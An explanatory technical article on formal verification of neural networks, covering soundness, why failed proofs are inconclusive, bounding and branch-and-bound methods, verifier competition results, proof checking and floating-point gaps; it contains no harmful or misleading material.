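# Turning formal verification results into pass, inconclusive and fail verdicts on safety requirements

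## Requirements, verifiers and the three verdicts

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a stated requirement. Engineers first applied it to hardware and conventional software, and researchers have since built tools that apply it to neural networks, the trained functions used in image classifiers, flight-control components and many other systems. A proof covers every input in a region, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone chose. However, the tools often stop without a proof, and the requirement may still be true. An organisation that has to record a result therefore needs an inconclusive verdict as well as pass and fail.

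### What a requirement states

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, a set of problems for testing verification tools, write the basic requirement as follows:

**for every x in C, h(x) > 0**

Here x is an input to the network and C is the region of inputs that the requirement covers. The margin h(x) is a number calculated from the network's output at x, and whoever writes the requirement chooses h so that h(x) is positive when the desired property holds.

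Suppose a classifier scores each possible label and answers with the highest-scoring one. An image x₀ shows a cat, and the requirement is that the answer must stay "cat" as long as no pixel value changes by more than a small amount ε. C is then the set of all images that differ from x₀ by at most ε in every pixel value. The margin is the score for "cat" minus the highest score among the other labels. If x₀ scores 4.1 for cat, 2.6 for dog and 1.9 for fox, its margin is 1.5. If another image in C scores 3.0 for cat and 3.2 for dog, its margin is −0.2, and that one image is enough to make the requirement false.

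Even a small ε allows too many images to test one by one. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the report on an annual contest between verification tools. Each image in the benchmark has 3,072 pixel values, and each value may move up or down by 1/255, which is one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. If we count only whole steps, C holds up to 3^3072 images, a number with 1,466 digits.

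Requirements on very different systems fit the same form. For the same competition, Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings. Under some of its requirements, the estimate must fall within an expected range for given ranges of readings. The margin can then be the distance from the estimate to the nearer end of the expected range, negative if the estimate falls outside it. C can also be larger than a small neighbourhood of one input. In a benchmark on control tasks, it is the whole bounded state space.

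The requirement also has to specify whether a margin of exactly zero is a violation. Zhou and colleagues treat it as one. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, require only that the margin not be negative, so a tie between "cat" and "dog" would satisfy their requirement but violate the one Zhou and colleagues use.

### Tools that prove and tools that search

A verifier is a tool that tries to prove a requirement. The leading ones calculate a number that provably lies below the margin everywhere in C, and if that number is positive, the requirement holds. A successful proof of this kind is called a certificate. A falsifier searches C for a counterexample, which is an input at which the property fails. A single counterexample proves the requirement false. Many verifiers run a falsifier before they attempt a proof, as Zhou and colleagues note, because the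 search takes less computation.

Soundness and completeness describe how far to trust a verifier's results. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false requirement as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every true requirement.

Either property is easy to get without the other. A tool that answered "unknown" to everything would be sound, and one that answered "proved" to everything would be complete. Szász and colleagues give a more realistic example, a search for adversarial inputs that returns "true" whenever it finds none. They count it as complete for the deployed network if the search runs on that network, since a true requirement has no counterexamples to find. It is not sound, because the search can miss a counterexample.

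SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 competition, is a falsifier that samples inputs and refines the most extreme outputs it finds. If none of them violates the requirement, it reports that the requirement holds, an answer its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". On one benchmark of 100 requirements, three other tools each proved 50 and refuted 50. SobolBox found 10 of the counterexamples, and Kaulen and colleagues record 33 penalties against it, a category that covers incorrect results and missing counterexamples.

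Soundness is therefore the property that matters for a pass. An incomplete verifier leaves some questions unanswered. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of neural networks, describes the typical case, in which the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove a true property, so the result is "don't know".

### Words with more than one meaning

Anyone who reads a verifier's output or the literature around it will meet several terms that can reverse the meaning of a result.

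The result most often misread is "unsat", which is the good result because it means that no violation exists. Many verifiers take the term from satisfiability solvers, programs that decide whether any assignment of values meets a set of conditions. The requirement "for every x in C, h(x) > 0" is false exactly when some x in C has h(x) ≤ 0, so an engineer describes the violation and asks the verifier for an input that matches it. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the theory behind the field's common query language, defines a query as satisfiable if such an input exists and unsatisfiable otherwise. A "sat" result therefore means that the requirement is violated, and it should come with a counterexample.

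*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of f(x) = x, where the output must be at least 1 for every x within 0.1 of 1. The corresponding query is whether any x in that region gives an output below 1. The input 0.99 does, so the query is satisfiable and the requirement is false. If the output only had to be at least 0.9, the query would be unsatisfiable and the requirement true.

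"Complete" has at least three other definitions:

- The developers of the verifier PyRAT call it complete for a common class of networks because, given enough time, it always returns true or false.
- *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time.
- *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) requires that the tool never return "unknown" and that every violation it reports be real.

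A complete verifier, as PyRAT's developers and the 2024 paper define it, must also return an answer when a requirement is false. A verifier that proved every true requirement but ran forever on some false ones would be complete in the sense defined earlier but incomplete by both of their definitions. It could still meet the 2019 survey's definition, because the survey treats termination as a separate property. The search that returns "true" when it finds no violation meets the 2019 definition, as long as the violations it reports are real, but fails the 2024 one because it produces no proofs.

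"False positive" is a worse term, because two sources can agree about what a tool does and still use the term in opposite senses. In *FAME* a positive is a proved property, so soundness means no false positives. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) a positive is an alarm, so a sound verifier never misses a violation but may produce false positives, meaning alarms about a safe network. Elsewhere the same survey calls a spurious counterexample a "false negative". "False proof" and "false alarm" are safer terms.

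A more serious difficulty is that Meng and colleagues allow the verifier only two answers, accept and reject, when they set out the possible errors. A safe network that the verifier cannot prove safe is therefore rejected. Separating "not proved" from "violated" requires a third answer.

The word "verified" can also mislead. Kaulen and colleagues list 2,575 "instances verified" for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, but that total includes 1,493 proofs and 1,082 violations. In their tables for individual benchmarks, the "Verified" column counts only proofs.

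Finally, "certification" can refer to a tool's proof or to an official approval. The competition report uses both senses. One benchmark's goal is to "certify" the stability of a controller, while Collins Aerospace writes of the approval that new aircraft products need from certification authorities. The *Vocabulary of terms used in communication protocols conformance testing* (1993), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), defines certification of conformity as an action by a third party. To avoid this confusion, it advises against using "self-certification" for a supplier's own statement. A developer who proves a property of its own network has a mathematical certificate but no official approval. A regulator may accept the proof as evidence, but it still has to judge whether the requirement was the right one and what else the product must satisfy.

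### From the tool's answer to the verdict

A requirement either holds or does not, and a tool can report a proof, report a violation or give no answer, so there are six combinations.

| | Tool reports a proof | Tool reports a violation | Tool gives no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requirement holds** | Correct proof | False alarm | Missed proof |
| **Requirement is violated** | False proof (soundness rules this out) | Real violation | Missed violation |
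| **Verdict** | Pass, if the verifier is sound | Fail, if the counterexample is valid | Inconclusive |

Soundness as defined above rules out only false proofs. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, for example, also requires a sound algorithm to produce only genuine counterexamples, which rules out false alarms as well. An assessor does not have to rely on that stronger guarantee, because anyone with the network can run the reported input and check the output. Completeness would rule out missed proofs, but only given enough time, and real verification runs have a time limit.

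Each column determines a verdict. If the verifier is sound, the first column contains only requirements that hold, so a proof can justify a pass. Once someone has checked the counterexample, the second column contains only violated requirements, so a valid counterexample can justify a fail. The third column contains requirements of both kinds, which can't be distinguished by the tool's answer, so the verdict is inconclusive. The verdict is also inconclusive if the tool crashes, if a falsifier searches and finds no violation, or if a tool reports a violation without a reproducible input.

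The competition scores its entrants in a similar way. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout, an error or an "unknown" earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150 points. The organisers generally do not know the true answer beforehand, so when two tools disagree, they accept a reported violation only if its counterexample is valid.

The number of inconclusive verdicts depends heavily on the strength of the tool and the time allowed, so it is a poor measure of how unsafe a network is. For example, the competition's Tiny ImageNet benchmark has 200 requirements on image classification. α,β-CROWN proved 137 of them and refuted 38, so an assessor with only that tool would record 137 passes, 38 fails and 25 inconclusive verdicts. Another entrant, NNV, proved none and refuted one, which would leave 199 inconclusive verdicts on the same requirements.

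"Inconclusive" was already a standard verdict in the conformance testing of communication protocols. ETSI's 1993 vocabulary uses it only for test outcomes that justify neither a pass nor a fail. The glossary in ETSI's *Testing, Interoperability and Technical Quality* has the same three verdicts.

A verdict records what the evidence establishes about one requirement. It should be kept separate from the release decision, the choice of whether to deploy the system, which also depends on the risk. For example, an airline could use the Collins Aerospace networks' estimates of remaining useful life to schedule maintenance on the ground, where a mechanic may inspect the part anyway, or to inform pilots in flight about a component's health. If the verdict on a requirement is inconclusive, it is inconclusive for both uses because the proof is missing in both, but the airline might reasonably accept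 the first use and refuse the second. If the airline recorded a "pass" because the ground use seemed safe enough, anyone who later considered the in-flight use would find a record that the requirement had been proved when it had not.

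## Why a failed proof is not a counterexample

Even a verifier with no bugs can fail to prove a requirement that the network satisfies. The set of outputs a network can produce usually has a very complicated shape, so most verifiers instead calculate a larger, simpler set that provably contains it, called an over-approximation. If the margin is positive throughout the larger set, it is positive for every output the network can produce, and the requirement holds. If the larger set contains a point with a negative margin, the network may be able to produce that point, or the point may lie in the extra space that the simplification added.

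### Two networks with the same bound

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to enclose the outputs. It keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity in the network and assumes the worst combination at every step. Two tiny networks show what can go wrong. Each takes one input x between −1 and 1, outputs the margin directly, and uses the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

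**Network A: h(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)**

**Network B: h(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x)**

The requirement is that h(x) > 0 for every x from −1 to 1. Network A satisfies it. At most one of the two ReLU terms is above zero at any x, and their sum is the distance of x from zero, so the margin never falls below 0.5. Network B violates the requirement for every x from 0.5 to 1, and its margin falls to −0.5 at x = 1.

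Interval arithmetic handles Network A as follows:

1. The input x lies between −1 and 1, and so does −x.
2. ReLU(x) therefore lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x).
3. The lowest possible margin is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5.

For Network B, ReLU(x) again lies between 0 and 1, so the lowest possible margin is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

The two results are identical, although the requirement holds for Network A and fails for Network B. In Network B the bound is exact, because the margin is −0.5 at x = 1. In Network A the margin could reach −0.5 only if both ReLU terms equalled 1, which would need x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic still gives −0.5 because it does not record that both terms depend on the same x. An assessor who sees only a lower bound of −0.5 therefore cannot tell whether the network violates the requirement.

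### Two ways to certify Network A

The first remedy is to split the region. Between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is always 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 0 − 1 = 0.5. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is always 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so the margin is again at least 0.5. The two pieces cover the whole region, so Network A meets its requirement.

The second remedy is to replace each ReLU with a straight line that never lies below it. This is a linear relaxation, and it keeps track of how each term depends on x. The line from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1 gives

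**ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2**

The two right-hand sides add up to 1, because the x in one cancels the −x in the other. The margin is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so no split is necessary. In a larger network, when a neuron's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the same line is u(z − l)/(u − l).

Neither remedy certifies Network B. After a split at zero, the right-hand piece still has a bound of −0.5. The linear relaxation gives h(x) ≥ 0.5 − (x + 1)/2 = −x/2, whose minimum, at x = 1, is also −0.5. No sound method can produce a positive bound here, because the true minimum is negative.

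Practical tools use more elaborate versions of these ideas. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the developers' descriptions of 13 entrants. α,β-CROWN passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, which are symmetric many-sided shapes that record how different quantities depend on the same inputs.

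### Spurious counterexamples and refinement

Linear relaxations can fail on true requirements too. Consider a third network on the same region:

**Network C: h(x) = 0.25 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x)**

ReLU(2x) is always twice ReLU(x), so the margin is 0.25 + ReLU(x). This is never below 0.25, so the requirement is true. A verifier that relaxes each neuron separately does not use that relationship. At x = 0, the line above ReLU(x) has the value 0.5, while ReLU(2x) may be as low as 0, so the relaxed margin is 0.25 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.25.

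This result includes an input, x = 0, that violates the requirement in the relaxed problem. The real network has a margin of 0.25 at that input, so it meets the requirement there. A point that violates the requirement in the relaxed problem but not in the real network is called a spurious counterexample.

A spurious counterexample is still useful because it shows where the relaxation is loose. In the relaxed problem, ReLU(x) was 0.5 at x = 0, but in the real network it is 0. A verifier can then split the region at x = 0, where that neuron switches on. On the left, both terms are 0 and the margin is 0.25. On the right, the terms are exactly x and 2x, so the margin is 0.25 + x. The margin is positive in both pieces, so both are safe.

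In counterexample-guided refinement, the verifier solves a relaxed problem, runs the real system on the input that appears to violate the requirement, and stops if the violation is real. Otherwise it tightens the relaxation where it differed from the real system and tries again. Engineers used this method on hardware and software before anyone applied it to neural networks. CORA does something similar with whole sets, repeatedly enclosing the inputs that might be unsafe in a smaller set and analysing that set.

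| | True minimum of h | Interval arithmetic | Linear relaxation | Linear relaxation after a split at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Network B** | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Network C** | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The −0.25 for Network C is the best that any linear relaxation of one neuron at a time can achieve. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues calculated the best bounds such relaxations can give on image classifiers, and found them little better than the bounds from methods that need less computation. A wide gap remained between what the relaxations could prove and what attacks could disprove.

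Later tools got past the barrier by relating neurons to one another or by splitting. In Network C, adding the fact that the second ReLU term is at least twice the first is enough to prove a margin of at least 0.25 without any split. α,β-CROWN adds constraints of this general type, known as cutting planes. König's *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025) describes another tool, MN-BaB, that combines constraints on several neurons with splitting.

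### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns splitting into a systematic procedure:

1. Calculate a lower bound on the margin over the region. If it is positive, this region is finished.
2. If not, run the network on the most suspicious input. If the margin there is zero or negative, stop and report a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, split the region into smaller pieces and repeat the procedure on each one.

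The tool has proved the requirement once it has verified every piece of the region. If time runs out with any piece left, it has no proof, even if it has verified 99% of the region.

A single split is enough on Network A with interval arithmetic. The second step finds the violation on Network B as soon as the tool tries x = 1. Without that step, the tool would keep splitting Network B forever, because the piece that contains x = 1 always has a negative bound. Stopping it after an hour would give the same "no answer" that a true but difficult requirement can produce.

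A verifier can split either the inputs or the neurons. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, halving the range of each value once would create 2^3072 pieces. Splitting a neuron means handling two cases separately, one where its input z is positive, so ReLU(z) = z, and one where it is not, so ReLU(z) = 0. Once the verifier has fixed the case for every neuron, the network is a linear function and its minimum is easy to calculate exactly. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

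The competition indicates how much these techniques add. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without any splitting. One benchmark contains 200 requirements on classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples and proved nothing. α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound and cutting planes, also found 33 counterexamples but proved 127 requirements. At least 127 of the 167 requirements that SuperSimple left open were therefore true. The benchmark's proposers had removed the requirements that basic linear bounds could prove, which makes it unusually hard for simple tools but also a fair picture of what remains after a first attempt has failed.

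### Why complete verifiers run out of time

A complete verifier may need a very long time to finish. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying networks with ReLU neurons is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm is fast on every case.

The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built with ideas from the 2017 paper, illustrates the difficulty. Each of its networks encodes a 3-SAT formula, which is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" whose variables are either true or false. Deciding whether some choice of values makes every clause true is an NP-complete problem.

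If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one neuron can check one clause. For the example above, ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) is 0 if at least one of the three parts is true and 1 if all are false. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these terms over all clauses, so it reaches 1 only when every clause is true. To rule out fractional values, a second output is positive whenever a variable lies strictly between 0 and 1. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when the first output can reach 1 while the second is at most 0. A verifier that could quickly decide this for every such network could also quickly solve every 3-SAT formula.

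NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and many practical cases are much easier. The networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each have 300 ReLU neurons. In principle, these neurons can be on or off in up to 2^300 combinations, a 91-digit number. When researchers first verified these networks, some requirements took days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 requirements with a limit of 116 seconds per requirement. With good bounds, a tool can establish that many neurons cannot switch within the region and discard huge groups of combinations at once.

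Verification of other requirements still times out. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 requirements about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The tool timed out on 2,994 (5%). The timeout rate varied between networks, which affects how they compare. For one classifier, the tool proved that the answer was correct and stable for 66.04% of test images and timed out on 6.58%. For a wider version of the same design, it proved 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%.

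The true robustness could be anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62% for the narrower network and from 60.28% to 74.61% for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust. Counting timeouts as violations would make the narrower network look better by almost six percentage points.

The way a network expresses a function also affects whether a proof succeeds. Rewriting Network C as 0.25 + ReLU(x) doesn't change its output for any input, but interval arithmetic then immediately gives the correct bound of 0.25. ReLUSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, instead makes a network harder to verify. It produces an equivalent network by altering neurons that a verifier would not otherwise need to split. This doesn't change whether the requirement is true, so any extra failures reflect only the difficulty of the proof. In the 2026 competition, the ReLUSplitter benchmark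 had 120 requirements, a mixture of originals and rewritten versions. SuperSimple left 68 of them open, and α,β-CROWN proved that all 68 were true.

### How much the best tools leave undecided

Even the strongest tools in the competition sometimes stop without an answer. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 requirements in the regular track, which consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the entrants voted to include. Those benchmarks add up to 2,699 requirements in the results that Kaulen and colleagues report, so 124 (4.6%) remained unsettled. The same tool won again in 2026, settling 3,164 of 3,373 requirements and leaving 6.2% unsettled.

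| Requirements without a correct answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **α,β-CROWN (first in both years)** | 124 of 2,699 (4.6%) | 209 of 3,373 (6.2%) |
| **Runner-up (NeuralSAT, then Vibecheck)** | 262 of 2,699 (9.7%) | 265 of 3,373 (7.9%) |
| **PyRAT (third in both years)** | 607 of 2,699 (22.5%) | 694 of 3,373 (20.6%) |
| **α,β-CROWN, with the extended track included** | 267 of 3,448 (7.7%) | 209 of 3,618 (5.8%) |

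These counts include a few incorrect answers, such as one by α,β-CROWN in 2026. Several hard benchmarks moved from the extended track into the regular one, so the rise in the winner's share from 4.6% to 6.2% does not mean that the tool got worse. With both tracks included, its share fell from 7.7% to 5.8%, although the benchmarks still differed between the years.

The averages also combine very different results for different types of network. All 124 requirements that α,β-CROWN left open in the 2025 regular track concerned image classification, and 71 of them were among the 200 in the CIFAR-100 benchmark. In 2026 it left 40 of 200 open on that benchmark. Its largest group of open requirements that year, 77 of 200, came from vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the design behind most language models. An organisation therefore cannot assume that 5% of the verdicts on its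 own system will be inconclusive. Many competition benchmarks were also filtered to remove the easiest requirements, and developers can tune their tools for the contest.

The requirements that a verification tool leaves open can be all true or almost all false, as two benchmarks from 2026 show. In SAT ReLU, Manino knew beforehand that half of the 100 requirements were true and half were false. The tool NNV found all 50 violations and proved nothing, so every requirement it left open was true. In the competition's version of SoundnessBench, some requirements have violations that the designers hid from standard search methods. CORA proved 14 of the 60 requirements there and found no counterexamples. α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 45, so almost all of the 46 requirements that CORA left open were false.

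### A failed proof as evidence

A failed proof is some evidence that a requirement is false, so calling it inconclusive may seem too generous. A sound verifier never certifies a false requirement but certifies many true ones, so false requirements make up a larger share of those it fails to certify than of the full set. The size of this effect is easy to calculate.

Suppose that 10% of an organisation's requirements are false, and that its verifier certifies 80% of the true ones and does not search for counterexamples. Out of 1,000 requirements, 100 are false and 900 are true. The verifier certifies 720 of the true ones and none of the false ones, which leaves 280 without a certificate. Of those, 100 are false, or about 36%. In general, if p is the share of requirements that are false and c is the share of true ones that the verifier certifies, then

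**P(false | not certified) = p / (p + (1 − c)(1 − p))**

A rise from 10% to 36% is enough to justify an investigation but not to record a violation. If the organisation recorded all 280 as fails, 180 of those records would be wrong, and engineers could spend weeks trying to repair networks that, like Network A, have no fault.

The 36% also depends heavily on both assumptions. If the verifier certified 99% of true requirements, a failure would raise the probability to 92%. If it certified none, the probability would stay at 10% because a failure would carry no information.

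The starting share varies just as much. König ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers with nine different sizes of allowed pixel change, and the figures here are for one of those sizes. On the ReLU networks that read handwritten digits, the three verifiers that use graphics processors (GPUs) together settled 2,308 requirements, of which 128 (6%) were false. On the ReLU networks for small colour photographs, they settled 2,364, of which 2,262 (96%) were false. If we use these shares as starting points and keep the 80% certification rate, a failed proof implies a 23% probability of violation for the digit networks and 99% for the photograph networks. These figures are rough because unsettled requirements may differ from settled ones.

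Even a 99% violation rate across a group of requirements does not identify an input on which this particular network goes wrong. Where violations are that common, a search will often find such an input, and the organisation can then record a fail based on that input.

A search that finds no violation lowers the probability that one exists. Suppose the organisation also runs a falsifier that finds 90% of violations. It misses 10 of the 100 false requirements, so 190 requirements remain open, including the 180 true ones that the verifier could not certify. The probability of a violation among those 190 is about 5%, below the initial 10%. The assumed 90% would be far too high for violations as well hidden as those in SoundnessBench.

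The vision transformer benchmark comes close to this situation. Before the competition, its proposers removed requirements that a strong attack could violate or that simple linear bounds could easily prove. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200, and no entrant found a violation in any of the 200. For the other 77, the failed proof was weak evidence of a violation, and the failed attack was evidence against one.

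## What a proof must cover before it justifies a pass

A verifier's report of a proof concerns a file that describes a network, a region of numbers and a formula. A requirement concerns a running system in the conditions where people will use it. An assessor who wants to move from "the tool reports a proof" to "the requirement passes" needs five premises:

1. Method: the mathematical method can prove only requirements that are true.
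2. Implementation: the verifier's code carries out that method correctly.
3. Deployment: the property carries over from the model in the file to the system that will run.
4. Region: the region C contains every input in the operating domain, the conditions in which the system has to work.
5. Formula: the margin h(x) is positive only when the system does what the requirement asks.

Soundness, as defined earlier, covers the method and its implementation. The other three premises depend on how the organisation used the tool, so even a perfect verifier can't guarantee them.

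### Sound methods and faulty code

In 2011 the aviation standards body RTCA published DO-333, a supplement on formal methods to its software standard DO-178C. Under DO-333, an analysis counts as formal only if its method is sound, but the method doesn't have to be complete. The developer has to justify the method's soundness and state the assumptions behind each analysis.

A single tool can contain both sound and unsound methods. NNV, for example, normally proves requirements by enclosing the network's outputs. Its developers told Kaulen and colleagues that for larger networks it also has a statistical method, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. An assessor therefore needs to know which tool and which method produced a result.

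For the methods in the previous section, the argument for soundness is short, so mistakes are more likely in the code than in the argument. In the 2023 competition, the developers of the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every requirement in a benchmark on vision transformers, and no entrant found a violation that contradicted them. Zhou and colleagues recount that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

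The competition's scoring can't reliably detect such errors, because a false proof gets as many points as a correct one unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

Zhou and colleagues designed SoundnessBench to expose false proofs without help from a rival tool. For each false requirement, they picked an input near the edge of the region and trained the network to misclassify it by a small amount while resisting attacks everywhere else in the region. They then attacked each region with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, ran a second suite of attacks, and discarded any planted counterexample that the attacks exposed. This left 206 planted counterexamples in 26 small networks. They also included ordinary requirements so that developers couldn't assume every requirement was false.

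Any proof of one of the 206 false requirements must be wrong. Three of the four verifiers produced such proofs:

| Verifier and setting | False proofs | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| **α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons** | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| **α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs** | 7 of 206 | Average pooling |
| **NeuralSAT, splitting neurons** | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| **NeuralSAT, splitting inputs** | 4 of 206 | Average pooling |
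| **Marabou, 2023 version** | 29 of 206 | Tanh and vision transformer |
| **Marabou, 2024 version** | 0 of 186 | None |
| **PyRAT** | 0 of 186 | None |

The last two could not run on the vision transformers, which account for the other 20 requirements.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, the library that the two tools use to calculate bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library calculated bounds as if each step of the window were as long as the window. The benchmark's networks used a different step length, so the library gave wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers fixed the fault after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Before the fix, an assessor who ran both verifiers might have taken their agreement as independent confirmation, even though both proofs relied on the same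 faulty calculation.

The designers chose the requirements to be as deceptive as possible, so these counts don't estimate how often a proof is false in ordinary use. No verifier produced a false proof on the plain ReLU networks without pooling. The faults involved less common layers, so an organisation should find out whether anyone has tested its verifier on the layer types in its own network.

A tool's search for counterexamples can also hide faults in its proofs. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (July 2026), Tsao and Talbot ran four verifiers on nine requirements from the SAT ReLU benchmark with that search switched off. α,β-CROWN reported false proofs for two of the nine, as did PyRAT when it ran on a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN had made no errors on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where it used the search and different settings.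 Tsao and Talbot attribute such errors to rounding. SAT ReLU is unusually sensitive to rounding because its violations occur only at isolated inputs where one output reaches exactly 1. Even so, proofs most need to be correct for requirements whose violations no search can find.

Evidence that a verifier is sound also applies only to the version tested. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran nine years of releases of ESBMC, a verifier for C programs, on neural network code. Incorrect verdicts reached 295 in the 2022–2023 period because of a faulty algorithm unrelated to neural networks. They fell to zero in 2024, rose to ten in 2025 and returned to zero in 2026.

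### Proofs that a second program can check

An organisation can have a large, complicated verifier output its proof and use a much simpler program to check each step, so that it doesn't have to trust the verifier itself. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes this approach and its implementation in Marabou.

Network A from the previous section gives a small example. Its margin is h = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and x lies between −1 and 1. The verifier has to prove that no such x gives h ≤ 0. It splits the region at zero:

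- When x is between 0 and 1, the network reduces to the equation h + x = 1.5. A violation would need h ≤ 0, and the region requires x ≤ 1. Adding the two inequalities gives h + x ≤ 1, which contradicts the equation.
- When x is between −1 and 0, the equation is h − x = 1.5. A violation would need h ≤ 0, and the region requires −x ≤ 1. Adding them gives h − x ≤ 1, another contradiction.

The proof log has to record only the split and the multiplier applied to each inequality before adding, which is 1 in every case here. The checker confirms that the two pieces cover the region and that the sums contradict the equations. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, so the same kind of check works for much larger ReLU networks. If a rounding error made the verifier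 produce a false proof, the check fails, the user gets a warning, and the verdict is inconclusive.

If a proof passes its check, the assessor no longer has to trust the verifier's search, shortcuts and internal arithmetic, but still has to trust the checker. Marabou's original checker was a C++ program that could make rounding errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. They proved that the checker's central use of the Farkas lemma is correct, along with some properties of the surrounding code, but they did not prove the whole program correct. The new checker is slower than the original.

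A checked proof can also start from the wrong equations. If a verifier misreads a pooling layer and writes the wrong equations for it, a checker that accepts those equations will approve a valid proof about the wrong network. To catch the error, the checker or another program would have to independently derive the equations from the network file.

Proof size is a practical limit because the log needs an entry for every piece of a region, and the verifier may split a region many thousands of times. A method that always produced short proofs would establish that NP = coNP, a statement in complexity theory that may well be false. Researchers have still made typical proofs much smaller. The best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes intermediate results that the final proof doesn't need. Average reductions ranged from 37% to 82% in proof size and from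 30% to 88% in checking time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) instead proposes a proof in two parts. One part shows that a simplified network meets the requirement, and the other shows that the simplified network over-approximates the original.

Only some verifiers can produce proof logs. For the others, an organisation has to rely on tests such as SoundnessBench, which can reveal faults in a verifier but can't show that none remain.

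### Arithmetic in the deployed system

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with real numbers. A deployed network normally uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so it rounds after almost every operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result.

The exact value of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 is 1, but a computer using double precision can get 0 or 1, depending on the order of operations. Double-precision numbers have 53 significant binary digits, so just above 2^53 they can represent only every second whole number. If the computer works from left to right, it rounds 2^53 + 1 down to 2^53, subtracts 2^53 and gets 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, the same thing happens at 2^24, or 16,777,216.

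Suppose a network's margin is this sum minus 0.5. In real arithmetic, the margin is 0.5, so the requirement holds, but a system that adds from left to right calculates −0.5 and violates it.

The problem remains even if the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If it subtracts first, both of its bounds on the sum are exactly 1. Those bounds are correct for the real-number sum, but the deployed system can still output 0 if it adds in a different order. The verifier would have to account for every order the system might use. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that ONNX, the standard file format for networks, doesn't record the order. Parallel processors may vary it between runs, and some software selects a different algorithm depending on the workload.

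Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A practically sound verifier would have to prove a stronger statement:

**for every x in C that the system can represent, and every margin z that the system can produce at x, z ≥ 0**

Researchers have proved that verification methods which correctly bound a network's outputs in real-number arithmetic do not in general bound the outputs of the deployed network, where calculations are rounded. They also built networks whose behaviour depended on details of the computing environment, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed outputs correctly. Because these networks were designed to do this, the experiments show what a malicious supplier could do, but they don't measure how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network.

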